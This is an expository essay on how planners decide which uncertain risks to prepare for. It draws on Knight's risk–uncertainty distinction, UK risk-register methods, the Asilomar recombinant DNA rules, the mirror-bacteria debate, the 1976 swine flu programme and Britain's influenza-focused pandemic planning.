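# Preparing for plausible but uncertain AI scenarios: how expert bodies choose which future risks to plan for

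## Plausible, probable and worth preparing for

Preparedness planning means deciding which possible events deserve money, equipment and rules before they happen. Governments do it for floods, power cuts and epidemics. In recent years governments, scientific panels and AI companies have begun to do it for artificial intelligence, where the possibilities range from a slowdown in progress to AI systems that people can no longer control. They have to decide before anyone can say how likely these events are, a problem that biologists, pandemic planners and climate scientists faced much earlier. Nobody can prepare for everything, so planners have to narrow the list, and they often describe the events that remain as "plausible". People use that word in several senses, and they use "risk" and "uncertainty" just as loosely.

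### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual starting point is a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He kept the word "risk" for chances that someone can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or from the record of many similar cases, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases from which to measure the chances. A fire insurer faces risk because it knows fairly well how many houses will burn this year, though not which ones. A government that wonders whether AI systems will slip out of human control by 2030 faces uncertainty because it has no record of similar cases to consult.

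Knight argued, however, that the distinction makes no practical difference in a single decision, because a person who has to act turns an opinion into rough odds and then treats them like any other odds. The advantage of measured risks appears over many cases, where good and bad luck cancel out. Planners without statistics therefore still have to judge how likely something is, though their judgment may be poor and no run of similar cases will correct it.

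*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the American research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of cause and effect, the probabilities of the main variables, or how to value the outcomes. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, uses the term for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. For decisions about AI, the most useful definition draws on both and covers situations in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the full list of outcomes. Disputes about values are better treated separately, since two people can agree on every fact about a danger and still disagree about how much to spend on it.

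A planner facing Knight's kind of uncertainty can still ask a good expert for a best guess. Under deep uncertainty, good experts give different guesses because they hold different theories of how the system works, and the average of their guesses may not fit any of those theories.

### Forecasts, scenarios and reasonable worst cases

A forecast states how likely an event is or when it will happen. "A 10% chance of a national power failure within five years" is a forecast. With enough forecasts, one can check how accurate the forecaster is.

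A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict what will happen. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI. It declined to estimate how likely any of them was, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each. Failing to happen therefore does not refute such a scenario. Scenarios are useful for testing a plan, but they are much less help to an official deciding how much to spend, because on their own they give no probability to weigh against the cost.

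British risk planning combines plausibility and probability in the "reasonable worst case". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The guide accompanies the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Internal instructions released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) asked officials for a version of each risk that was "challenging yet plausible" and based on appropriate background information.

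Officials then estimate how likely the scenario they have described is. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the reasonable worst case will occur at least once in the assessment period. The register sorts these chances into five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. The period is two years for malicious threats, which can change quickly, and five years for everything else, so percentages for the two groups cannot be compared directly. At a constant rate, a 4% chance over two years is equivalent to almost 10% over five.

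A reasonable worst case is worse than what the government expects but milder than the worst conceivable course of events, since officials have already excluded the extremes. Readers can easily mistake it for a forecast, and the Cabinet Office warned in an earlier edition of the register that these scenarios do not predict the most likely course of events.

### Four meanings of "plausible"

Scenarios and reasonable worst cases both depend on a judgment of plausibility. Scholars who study scenarios treat plausibility as a requirement for every scenario, but Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, found no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. Four meanings recur.

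One test of plausibility is based on evidence. In its weak form, it requires only that no known fact rule the scenario out. More strictly, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, consider a scenario plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to regard it as "occurrable". They treat whether it is probable, consistent or desirable as separate questions.

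Another test of plausibility is causal coherence, which means that each step has to lead to the next and the parts must not contradict one another. The Government Office for Science applied a test of this kind when it removed inconsistent combinations of outcomes. In *A model of plausibility*, a psychological account of how people judge plausibility, Connell and Keane describe a highly plausible scenario as one that fits well with prior knowledge.

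Their account overlaps with a third meaning of "plausible", which is believable to experts or to the people who will use the scenario. In *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele proposed that users' judgments depend on the story and its internal structure, the credibility of its source and methods, and the users' own worldviews and habits of thought. If she is right, believability depends partly on the audience, and a panel of like-minded people may reject a future that a more mixed panel would keep.

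The fourth meaning of "plausible" combines likelihood with the strength of the knowledge behind it. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) reached this definition in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* after reviewing the definitions in use. They recommend that analysts state both a range of probabilities and a judgment of how good the supporting knowledge is. This meaning is the most demanding of the four and probably the most useful to a decision-maker. In ordinary speech, "plausible" could describe both a risk of "about 3%, from long records" and one of "somewhere between 1% and 20%, and we barely understand the mechanism", but the two call for different decisions.

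Whether a total failure of Britain's electricity supply counts as plausible depends on the definition. It is causally coherent, and the evidence does not rule it out. A cascading voltage surge blacked out large parts of Spain and Portugal in 2025, and the UK government can trace how a national failure at home would cause water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications to fail in turn. But the government calls such a failure "highly unlikely", so a body that used "plausible" to mean "reasonably likely" would exclude it. The government keeps it on the register as a risk of low likelihood and catastrophic impact. Its rule about discarding highly unlikely extremes applies to versions of a risk, and it treats a national failure as a separate risk. If officials had classified it as an extreme version of an ordinary power cut, the same rule might have removed it.

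Scholars disagree about whether plausibility differs from probability at all. Dahlman, in *What Does It Mean to be «Plausible»?*, identified twelve meanings of "plausible" in statements about legal evidence and argued that probability can express every one of them. Many scenario planners distinguish the two and prefer plausibility because, they hold, it lets people think beyond what past experience makes likely. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, surveyed the history of both terms and argued that planners need not choose between them and could combine them in more ways than the rival schools allowed.

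An experiment casts some doubt on the planners' hope. For *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of the causes behind two figures, monthly Covid-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price. Participants saw the current figure and gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The instructions asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values, depending on the group. For Covid-19 deaths, the "plausible" and "probable" ranges did not differ significantly, but the "surprising" ranges were wider. For house prices, the gap between high and low among participants who saw a simple diagram averaged about £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". With a more complicated diagram, the gaps were £85,000, £83,000 and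 £213,000.

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people interpret "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way. Their house-price data do show a small overall difference between the two words. The participants were also not specialists in either subject, so the finding may not apply to an expert panel. Still, a chair who asks such a panel for plausible extremes has little reason to assume that its members have looked far beyond what they think is likely.

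### When preparation pays

A body is unprepared if it passes up a measure that was worth taking given what it knew at the time. It overreacts if it puts more into preparation than it could reasonably have expected to save. Neither error depends on what happened next. A family that insures its house for forty years without a fire has not overreacted, and a family that goes without insurance has taken a bad gamble even if its house never burns.

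Glette-Iversen (2024), in *Contributions to Risk Analysis*, supports this way of judging. She separates assessments of unpredictability made before an event from those made afterwards, and she treats knowledge as justified belief, which can turn out to be false. Knight went further and allowed that some events are so revolutionary and so unexpected by everyone that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgment. But this standard makes excuses easy, since the people in charge can claim after any disaster that nobody knew. The best evidence therefore comes from documents written before the event, which can show what the advisers said, who disagreed with them, and what they could easily have checked.

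Disagreement about how likely an event is matters when it changes whether preparing is worthwhile. Suppose a preparation costs *C* and would save *S* if the event happened. If the event has probability *p*, the expected saving is *p* × *S*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is greater than *C*/*S*. A measure that costs 2 units and would save 50 is therefore worthwhile above a probability of 2/50, or 4%. If experts' estimates range from 1% to 20%, the decision depends on which estimate is right, because the expected saving is 0.5 units at 1%, a quarter of the cost, and 10 units at 20%, five times the cost.

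Suppose instead that a version of the measure costs 0.2 and still saves 50. The threshold drops to 0.2/50, or 0.4%. Even the most sceptical expert now expects the measure to save 0.5, more than it costs, so all the experts can support it while still disagreeing about the probability.

| Cost of preparing | Probability above which it pays | Net gain if the chance is 1% | Net gain if the chance is 20% |
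|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | −1.5 | +8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | +0.3 | +9.8 |

A planner needs to know whether the threshold falls inside the range of expert opinion. If it does, the planner can try to narrow the range, which may take years or prove impossible under deep uncertainty, or look for a cheaper measure. For example, a British official who knows only that an event falls in the 1–5% likelihood band cannot tell whether the measure costing 2 is worthwhile, because its threshold of 4% lies inside the band. The measure costing 0.2 is worthwhile anywhere in the band. Lempert and colleagues generalise the search for such measures by looking for robust strategies, which do reasonably well across many futures.

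Probability still matters when a measure is cheap. An expert who put the chance at 0.1% would be right, on that estimate, to reject even the cheap measure. A government also has to choose among cheap measures, because buying fifty at 0.2 each would cost 10.

The calculation also leaves out a lot, including side effects. If the preparation itself has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 100, its expected cost rises by 1, and the threshold for the measure that cost 2 rises from 4% to 6%.

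One reason to wait is that we may gain better evidence and lose little. But some measures take years to build, and starting late can leave them half finished when the event arrives. If the measure would then save only 10 of the 50, the threshold for starting late is 20%.

Irreversibility is harder to put into numbers. The sum is the same for a permanent loss of 50 and a repairable loss of 50. Knight thought that a decision on which someone's whole fortune or life depends is a special case, and that the importance of what is at stake should affect the choice along with the odds. Preparations can be irreversible too, as when a ban scatters a field's researchers and nobody can easily bring them back together.

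Finally, the calculation covers only one event, which somebody must already have thought of. Risk analysts sometimes add a category called "other" for outcomes that nobody has listed, an idea that Derbyshire and colleagues trace to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981. Derbyshire and colleagues object that admitting such outcomes exist does not stop them from coming as a surprise, and would rather planners identify and list as many of them as possible. The UK government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the disruption of essential services. For a stockpile or response team that serves this purpose, the relevant probability is the chance that any one of many events will require it, including some that no one has named.

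## Biologists and their own experiments: recombinant DNA in 1975, mirror bacteria since 2024

Biologists have twice planned for a hazard that had never occurred and that only their own experiments could create. In the 1970s they worried about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. Since 2024 they have worried about mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Neither group had past accidents from which to estimate the odds. The biologists of the 1970s resumed work under rules they expected to loosen, while those worried about mirror bacteria want nobody to create the organism.

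### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA. The Academy gave the task to a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already shelved his own plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter to *Science*, asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily from two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

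The eleven signatories gave a causal argument but no probability. *E. coli* commonly lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, so new DNA might spread from a laboratory strain into people, animals or plants, with unpredictable effects. The signatories called their concern one of "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that a pause would delay, and perhaps end, some worthwhile research. Several had pioneered the technique, so they were asking for a halt to work in their own field. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

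The signatories had also asked for an international meeting, which took place seven months later, from 24 to 27 February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where a panel on AI also met in 2009. About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended the 1975 meeting. They had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what conditions.

### Matching containment to estimated hazard

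The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each class of experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment and identifies experiments that nobody should attempt yet.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
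|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | No special requirement |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | As above, plus restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing ones, then safer ones as they become available |
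| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | As above, plus gloves, filtered vacuum lines and negative air pressure | Only those with a clearly impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that cannot grow outside the laboratory |
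| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or toxin genes; large cultures that make harmful products | None judged adequate | None judged adequate |

The participants admitted that they did not know how likely any of the dangers was. They ranked the experiments largely by asking how each one might cause harm. DNA from warm-blooded animals, for example, required more containment because it seemed more likely than DNA from other animals to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The participants were assessing plausibility in the sense of causal coherence, and roughly judging severity as well.

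The last column of the table describes biological containment, the newer of the two kinds of protection. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive in nature, and DNA carriers that could not move into other hosts. The participants expected such organisms to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", although the best of them were still under development. Weakened bacteria also let a laboratory continue most of its research while reducing the chance of an escape, so scientists who disagreed about the danger could accept the same rule.

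The participants called their risk classes interim assignments and wanted the strictest protection at the beginning. They also recommended annual meetings to reassess the rules, and research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the Asilomar scheme into formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for work with *E. coli*. In places they were stricter than the conference's recommendations. They were binding on researchers with NIH funding but not on private companies.

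Reassuring evidence came in over the next few years. British microbiologists had already given the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, to human volunteers, and reported in 1975 that it survived poorly in the gut. In 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA would not turn this strain into an epidemic pathogen. NIH researchers then tested one of the fears behind the 1974 letter by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

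NIH loosened the guidelines in a revision that took effect in January 1979, then loosened them several more times in the early 1980s. By then most routine experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

### What the organisers left off the agenda

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists the committee's members as Berg, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. They chose to focus on accidents. Baltimore told the participants at the opening session that they would not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying that time was short and gene therapy was still remote.

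Commercial use also received little attention. The *Summary Statement* mentions it only as a future safety problem, when industry, medicine or agriculture might apply the technique on a large scale. Yet Stanford had applied in November 1974 for a patent on the gene-splicing method of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

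The narrow agenda probably made it easier to reach agreement in four days. It also meant that a small group of molecular biologists had decided which dangers the meeting would consider before the other participants arrived. Leaving out weapons turned out to be a serious omission, since the Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Laboratory containment rules could not have prevented that programme, but participants at a meeting about potential hazards could at least have raised the possibility of such weapons.

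### Did the biologists overreact?

James Watson signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it. At Asilomar he opposed continuing the restrictions, and he spent the following years arguing that the danger was imaginary. The later record seems to support him. Berg himself wrote in 2008 that researchers had carried out countless recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to public health.

That record alone cannot show that the pause was a mistake, because nobody had it in 1974. The participants at Asilomar knew very little about whether altered bacteria could infect people or survive outside the laboratory, but they could see a coherent way for the bacteria to cause widespread harm. Given what they knew, it was reasonable to accept a small delay, seven months on two types of experiment, for time to think about the risk.

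The strict rules that followed are harder to defend. The participants conceded that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in nature, and said they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. Those specialists tested how feeble the K-12 strain was, cheaply and within months. If more of them had attended the conference, it might have started with milder rules for that strain.

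Defenders of Asilomar reply that its rules were designed to be loosened, and NIH did loosen them, but not until 1979, about four years after the first volunteer studies. Meanwhile the publicity had alarmed people outside science, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT. Some delay was reasonable, since one feeding study could not settle every question about animal viruses. Still, a provision for revising rules limits their burden only if somebody gathers the evidence and acts on it promptly. Probably the pause was justified and the next few years of caution about routine work were excessive.

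### The case against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror cell, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

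In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a technical report of about 300 pages. The paper starts from the fact that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore enter a person, animal or plant without provoking an adequate defence. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. If it found enough nutrients to grow, it could spread like an invasive species with few predators and repeatedly expose many species to fatal infection.

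Experiments support some of the steps. Mirror proteins, for example, resist the processing that immune systems rely on and do not reliably trigger antibodies. But nobody has observed a whole mirror organism, so the authors had to infer its behaviour from its parts. They say they "cannot rule out" a scenario in which it causes lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. Michael Kay, one of the authors, said they lacked the information for a definitive estimate of the risk, IFLScience reported.

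Most of the authors were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had promoted mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. Church later signed the *Science* paper, when that isolation seemed to be a reason why nothing in nature would hold the organism back. His change of mind is some evidence that the authors were not simply defending an old position, but it does not show that their biology is right.

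### Why act a decade early?

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives a range of 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years. Experts the UK government consulted broadly agreed that it was at least decades away, but would not rule out a breakthrough.

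The authors wanted to use that time because they did not trust containment. Laboratories have accidents, and bacteria can evolve around built-in safeguards. Even if a safeguard worked perfectly, another researcher could remove it or repeat the method without it. Treatments might protect some people and crops, but nobody could apply them to whole ecosystems.

They also argue that the world would lose little by not creating mirror bacteria. The bacteria might be used to make mirror-image drugs, but chemists can make such molecules in other ways. Unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, they therefore want nobody to create it, funders to refuse support, and governments to consider controls on a few of the key components. They propose no new limits on most research into mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells.

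One weak point is the claim that little is lost by abstaining. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a British expert roundtable, says that chemists cannot yet make some of the most promising mirror molecules in large quantities, and that the wish to do so is a main motive for developing mirror organisms. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) instead emphasizes that better chemistry could meet the need. If it does not, a permanent ban would deprive patients of some benefit, though it could still be worthwhile given the scale of the possible harm.

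### The response, 2025–2026

Many official and scientific bodies have supported the authors' main recommendation. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed it in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. WHO said in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. A 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised by the United Nations University, calls for a global forum and clear "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible.

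The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders either will not pay for attempts to create mirror life or want the work they fund to avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

Some of these endorsements are not independent checks on the biology. WHO relied heavily on the *Science* paper, and two of the paper's authors, Gregory Winter and Patrick Yizhi Cai, took part in the British roundtable. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee members all co-wrote the paper.

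Even so, participants at both meetings raised substantial doubts. The British participants pointed out that reversed molecules might also stop a bacterium from causing disease, for example by preventing it from entering cells. They did not know whether this handicap would outweigh its ability to hide from the immune system. They thought some existing antibiotics could treat an infection, and that work on detection and countermeasures should be in proportion to the threat's long timescale and low current likelihood. They opposed a ban on all mirror research but supported preventing the creation of mirror organisms that could reproduce.

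The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records the American workshop and is not a consensus report, contains sharper disagreements. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing and that views on it varied. Nicholas Adams suggested that natural barriers might prevent progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk, while Andrew Ellington thought that a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, might be a red line.

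Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who took part in earlier debates about dangerous research, assessed the risks in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026). They note that animals can make antibodies against a bacterial coat built from a mirror-form amino acid, so the immune system would not be completely defenceless. But they doubt that this response would be enough, and conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. Most of the recorded disagreement is about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be and how much supporting research to restrict. Few of the critics argue that anyone should build mirror bacteria now.

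### Timing, reversibility and the cost of restraint

Berg's committee acted when the technique already worked and several groups were about to extend it. The scientists who warned about mirror life acted at an earlier stage, before anyone had built even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. They had more time for analysis but much less chance to test their fears directly. The British roundtable concluded that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life existed. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making a mirror cell, and the scientists' *Science* paper recommends such work, but the results will leave some doubt about how immune systems would respond to a whole mirror organism.

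This limits how far the Asilomar approach can apply. Participants at Asilomar could start cautiously, permit safer experiments and revise the rules as they learned. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, argues that adaptive rules offer little protection here because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. Some speakers at the National Academies workshop wanted technical milestones at which researchers would stop and reassess. The two positions are compatible if the last milestone comes well before a living mirror cell, but biologists do not yet agree on where it should be.

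An escaped recombinant bacterium might also have been impossible to recall. The Asilomar participants accepted that risk for most experiments because they trusted weakened bacteria and laboratory barriers, and they deferred the experiments for which they thought these safeguards were inadequate. The biologists who warned about mirror life would defer the creation of any mirror organism. Later evidence could persuade governments to lift a ban, but a release might be irreversible.

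In 1974 restraint mainly affected working molecular biologists, who had experiments ready to run and then had to follow strict rules for several years. In 2024 far fewer people had to give anything up. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found limited federal spending on mirror life, chiefly two National Science Foundation awards in 2019 worth nearly $4 million in total. Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. That agreement may be harder to keep if the technology gets closer to working and more laboratories or companies have money invested in it. Drug developers and patients would also lose out if governments restricted useful mirror molecules along with mirror organisms.

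## Pandemic planning: swine flu in 1976, Britain's influenza plan, and Disease X

Pandemic planners have a short record of past events to work from, which the biologists lacked. Influenza caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and the first was far worse than the others. In 1976 American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated over 40 million people against a virus that never spread widely. British officials drew on the same record, prepared for influenza, and then faced a coronavirus in 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried to guard against this kind of mistake by asking researchers to prepare for a disease that nobody has identified yet, which it calls "Disease X".

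### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One soldier left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The public health specialist Harvey Fineberg recalled in a WNYC Studios interview that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) found the soldier had swine flu, the same type of virus that had caused the 1918 pandemic. Nobody had seen swine flu in people since the 1920s, according to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), so most younger Americans probably had little immunity to it.

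The government's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Soon afterwards David Sencer, the CDC's director, sent his superiors a memorandum proposing to vaccinate the whole population. He described a pandemic as a strong possibility, declined to estimate its probability, and said that the government had to decide within two weeks. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

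Field trials of the vaccine in June left doubts about the right dose for children. Insurers then refused to cover its manufacturers, and Congress dealt with the liability only after an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, which people at first feared was swine flu. Vaccination began in October. Swine flu never reappeared, but doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme in December.

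Joseph Califano, who became Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare a few weeks later, asked Fineberg and the historian Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) put the risk of dying from Guillain-Barré syndrome at about one in two million people vaccinated, which would mean some 20 deaths among 40 million. The CDC now estimates about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases among 40 million.

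### Making vaccine and giving it

In the *Reflections* chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. The decision to make vaccine was urgent because manufacturers had to prepare the virus and buy the eggs in which they grow it, but the decision to vaccinate the population could have waited. Because Sencer combined them, everyone from himself to the president had only two weeks to think about both.

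Russell Alexander, a member of the immunisation committee, suggested making the vaccine but holding it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He also asked what evidence would make the officials change course, and what they would do instead. The committee never answered him. Another member, Reuel Stallones, later described the group's logic as a table of four outcomes, in which people suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. The table left out side effects and the damage that a needless programme might do to trust in public health officials.

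Neustadt and Fineberg thought that Sencer should have tied mass vaccination to a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Without one, Ford had no grounds to reconsider as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible, with the probability "unknown". He had nothing to compare with what they had told him in March. Officials reviewed the programme in June, July and December, but they had never written down its assumptions, including that one dose would be enough, that stockpiling would be useless and that no new liability law would be necessary.

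The vaccine's side effects do not by themselves show that the programme was a mistake. At one death per two million people vaccinated, vaccinating 200 million Americans would have killed about 100. If the vaccine would have prevented 100,000 deaths in a severe pandemic, vaccinating everyone would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above 0.1%. Waiting for a trigger could also have led to deaths, since influenza can cross a country within weeks. Sencer had assumed that vaccinating everyone would take three months, and leading sceptics in the states said afterwards that they could have done it in two. If the delay would have halved the number of deaths prevented, vaccinating in advance was still the better choice if the chance of a severe pandemic was above about 0.2%.

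This is a better defence of Sencer than the programme's reputation suggests, but it holds only while the probability stays above the threshold. By October, when the first people received the vaccine, the virus had not turned up anywhere else, even though the southern hemisphere had just been through its winter. The chance of a pandemic must have been much lower than in March, but nobody had a procedure for re-estimating it. The calculation also leaves out the damage to the CDC's reputation, which Neustadt and Fineberg considered serious because people might ignore its next warning. Officials were probably right to order vaccine in March, but they probably overreacted in October when they began giving it to everyone without reassessing the danger.

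A trigger would not have removed all the difficulty. Researchers could not predict how deadly a new influenza virus would be from the virus itself, so officials who wanted proof would have had to wait until people had died somewhere in the world. Neustadt and Fineberg accepted this, and admitted that some of their advice benefited from hindsight.

### How the UK scores a national risk

British planners made a different mistake. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She traced much of the failure to the national risk assessment, the classified document on which the public risk register is based.

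The last assessment before Covid-19 dates from 2019. According to instructions that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, officials prepared it in five steps.

1. Government departments proposed risks, and the Cabinet Office kept those that had a credible possibility of occurring within two years. In general this meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, it was enough to have credible evidence that someone had the intent and the ability to carry them out, and that the UK was vulnerable.
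2. Officials set aside risks that resembled a more likely risk in their impact, since they wanted a representative list and not a complete one.
3. The responsible department wrote a reasonable worst case for each remaining risk.
4. The department estimated how likely that scenario was and how much harm it would do. Each type of harm received a score from 0 to 5, under seven headings that included human welfare, the economy and essential services.
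5. The Cabinet Office combined the scores into one figure for impact and plotted it against likelihood. The risks in the red part of this matrix were likely to need plans of their own. For the others, departments could plan for consequences that many emergencies share.

The likelihood floor is less of a change from earlier practice than it looks. Hallett notes that in 2014 and 2016 officials excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in five years. At a constant rate, that is also 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year horizon now applies only to malicious threats. The government counts AI among the slower "chronic" risks, which it assesses by a separate method.

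In the pandemic entry of the 2022 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also released, officials assumed that half the population, about 33.5 million people, would fall ill. They assumed that 4% of those people would need hospital care and 2.5% would die, which comes to 1.34 million hospital patients and about 840,000 deaths. The scenario scored 103 out of a possible 145 across the seven headings, with the maximum for economic harm and zero for environmental harm. Its overall impact rating was 5 out of 5.

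### How influenza came to stand for all pandemics

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. In 2018 a senior health official told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that there was a 3% chance of a pandemic in any given year, based on the three pandemics of the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. A 3% annual chance is about 14% over five years, but this is the chance of a pandemic of any severity, not the chance of the worst case. Of the three pandemics, only the one in 1918 was remotely comparable to the worst case.

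The assessments also contained a second scenario, for a new infectious disease other than influenza. Officials based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. The 2019 version of this scenario had 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths in the UK, compared with 32.8 million casualties and 820,000 deaths for influenza. Covid-19 later killed over 200,000 people in the UK, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). That is about a thousand times the deaths in the SARS-like scenario and a quarter of those in the influenza scenario, in which nobody acted to slow the spread.

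Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, criticise the British method for its short horizon and its likelihood floor. Neither seems to explain the failure to prepare for Covid-19. Two new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, so a coronavirus pandemic would easily have passed a floor of 1 in 100,000. A more likely cause is the preference for representative risks in the second step, because officials assumed that influenza was similar enough to other pandemics to represent them all.

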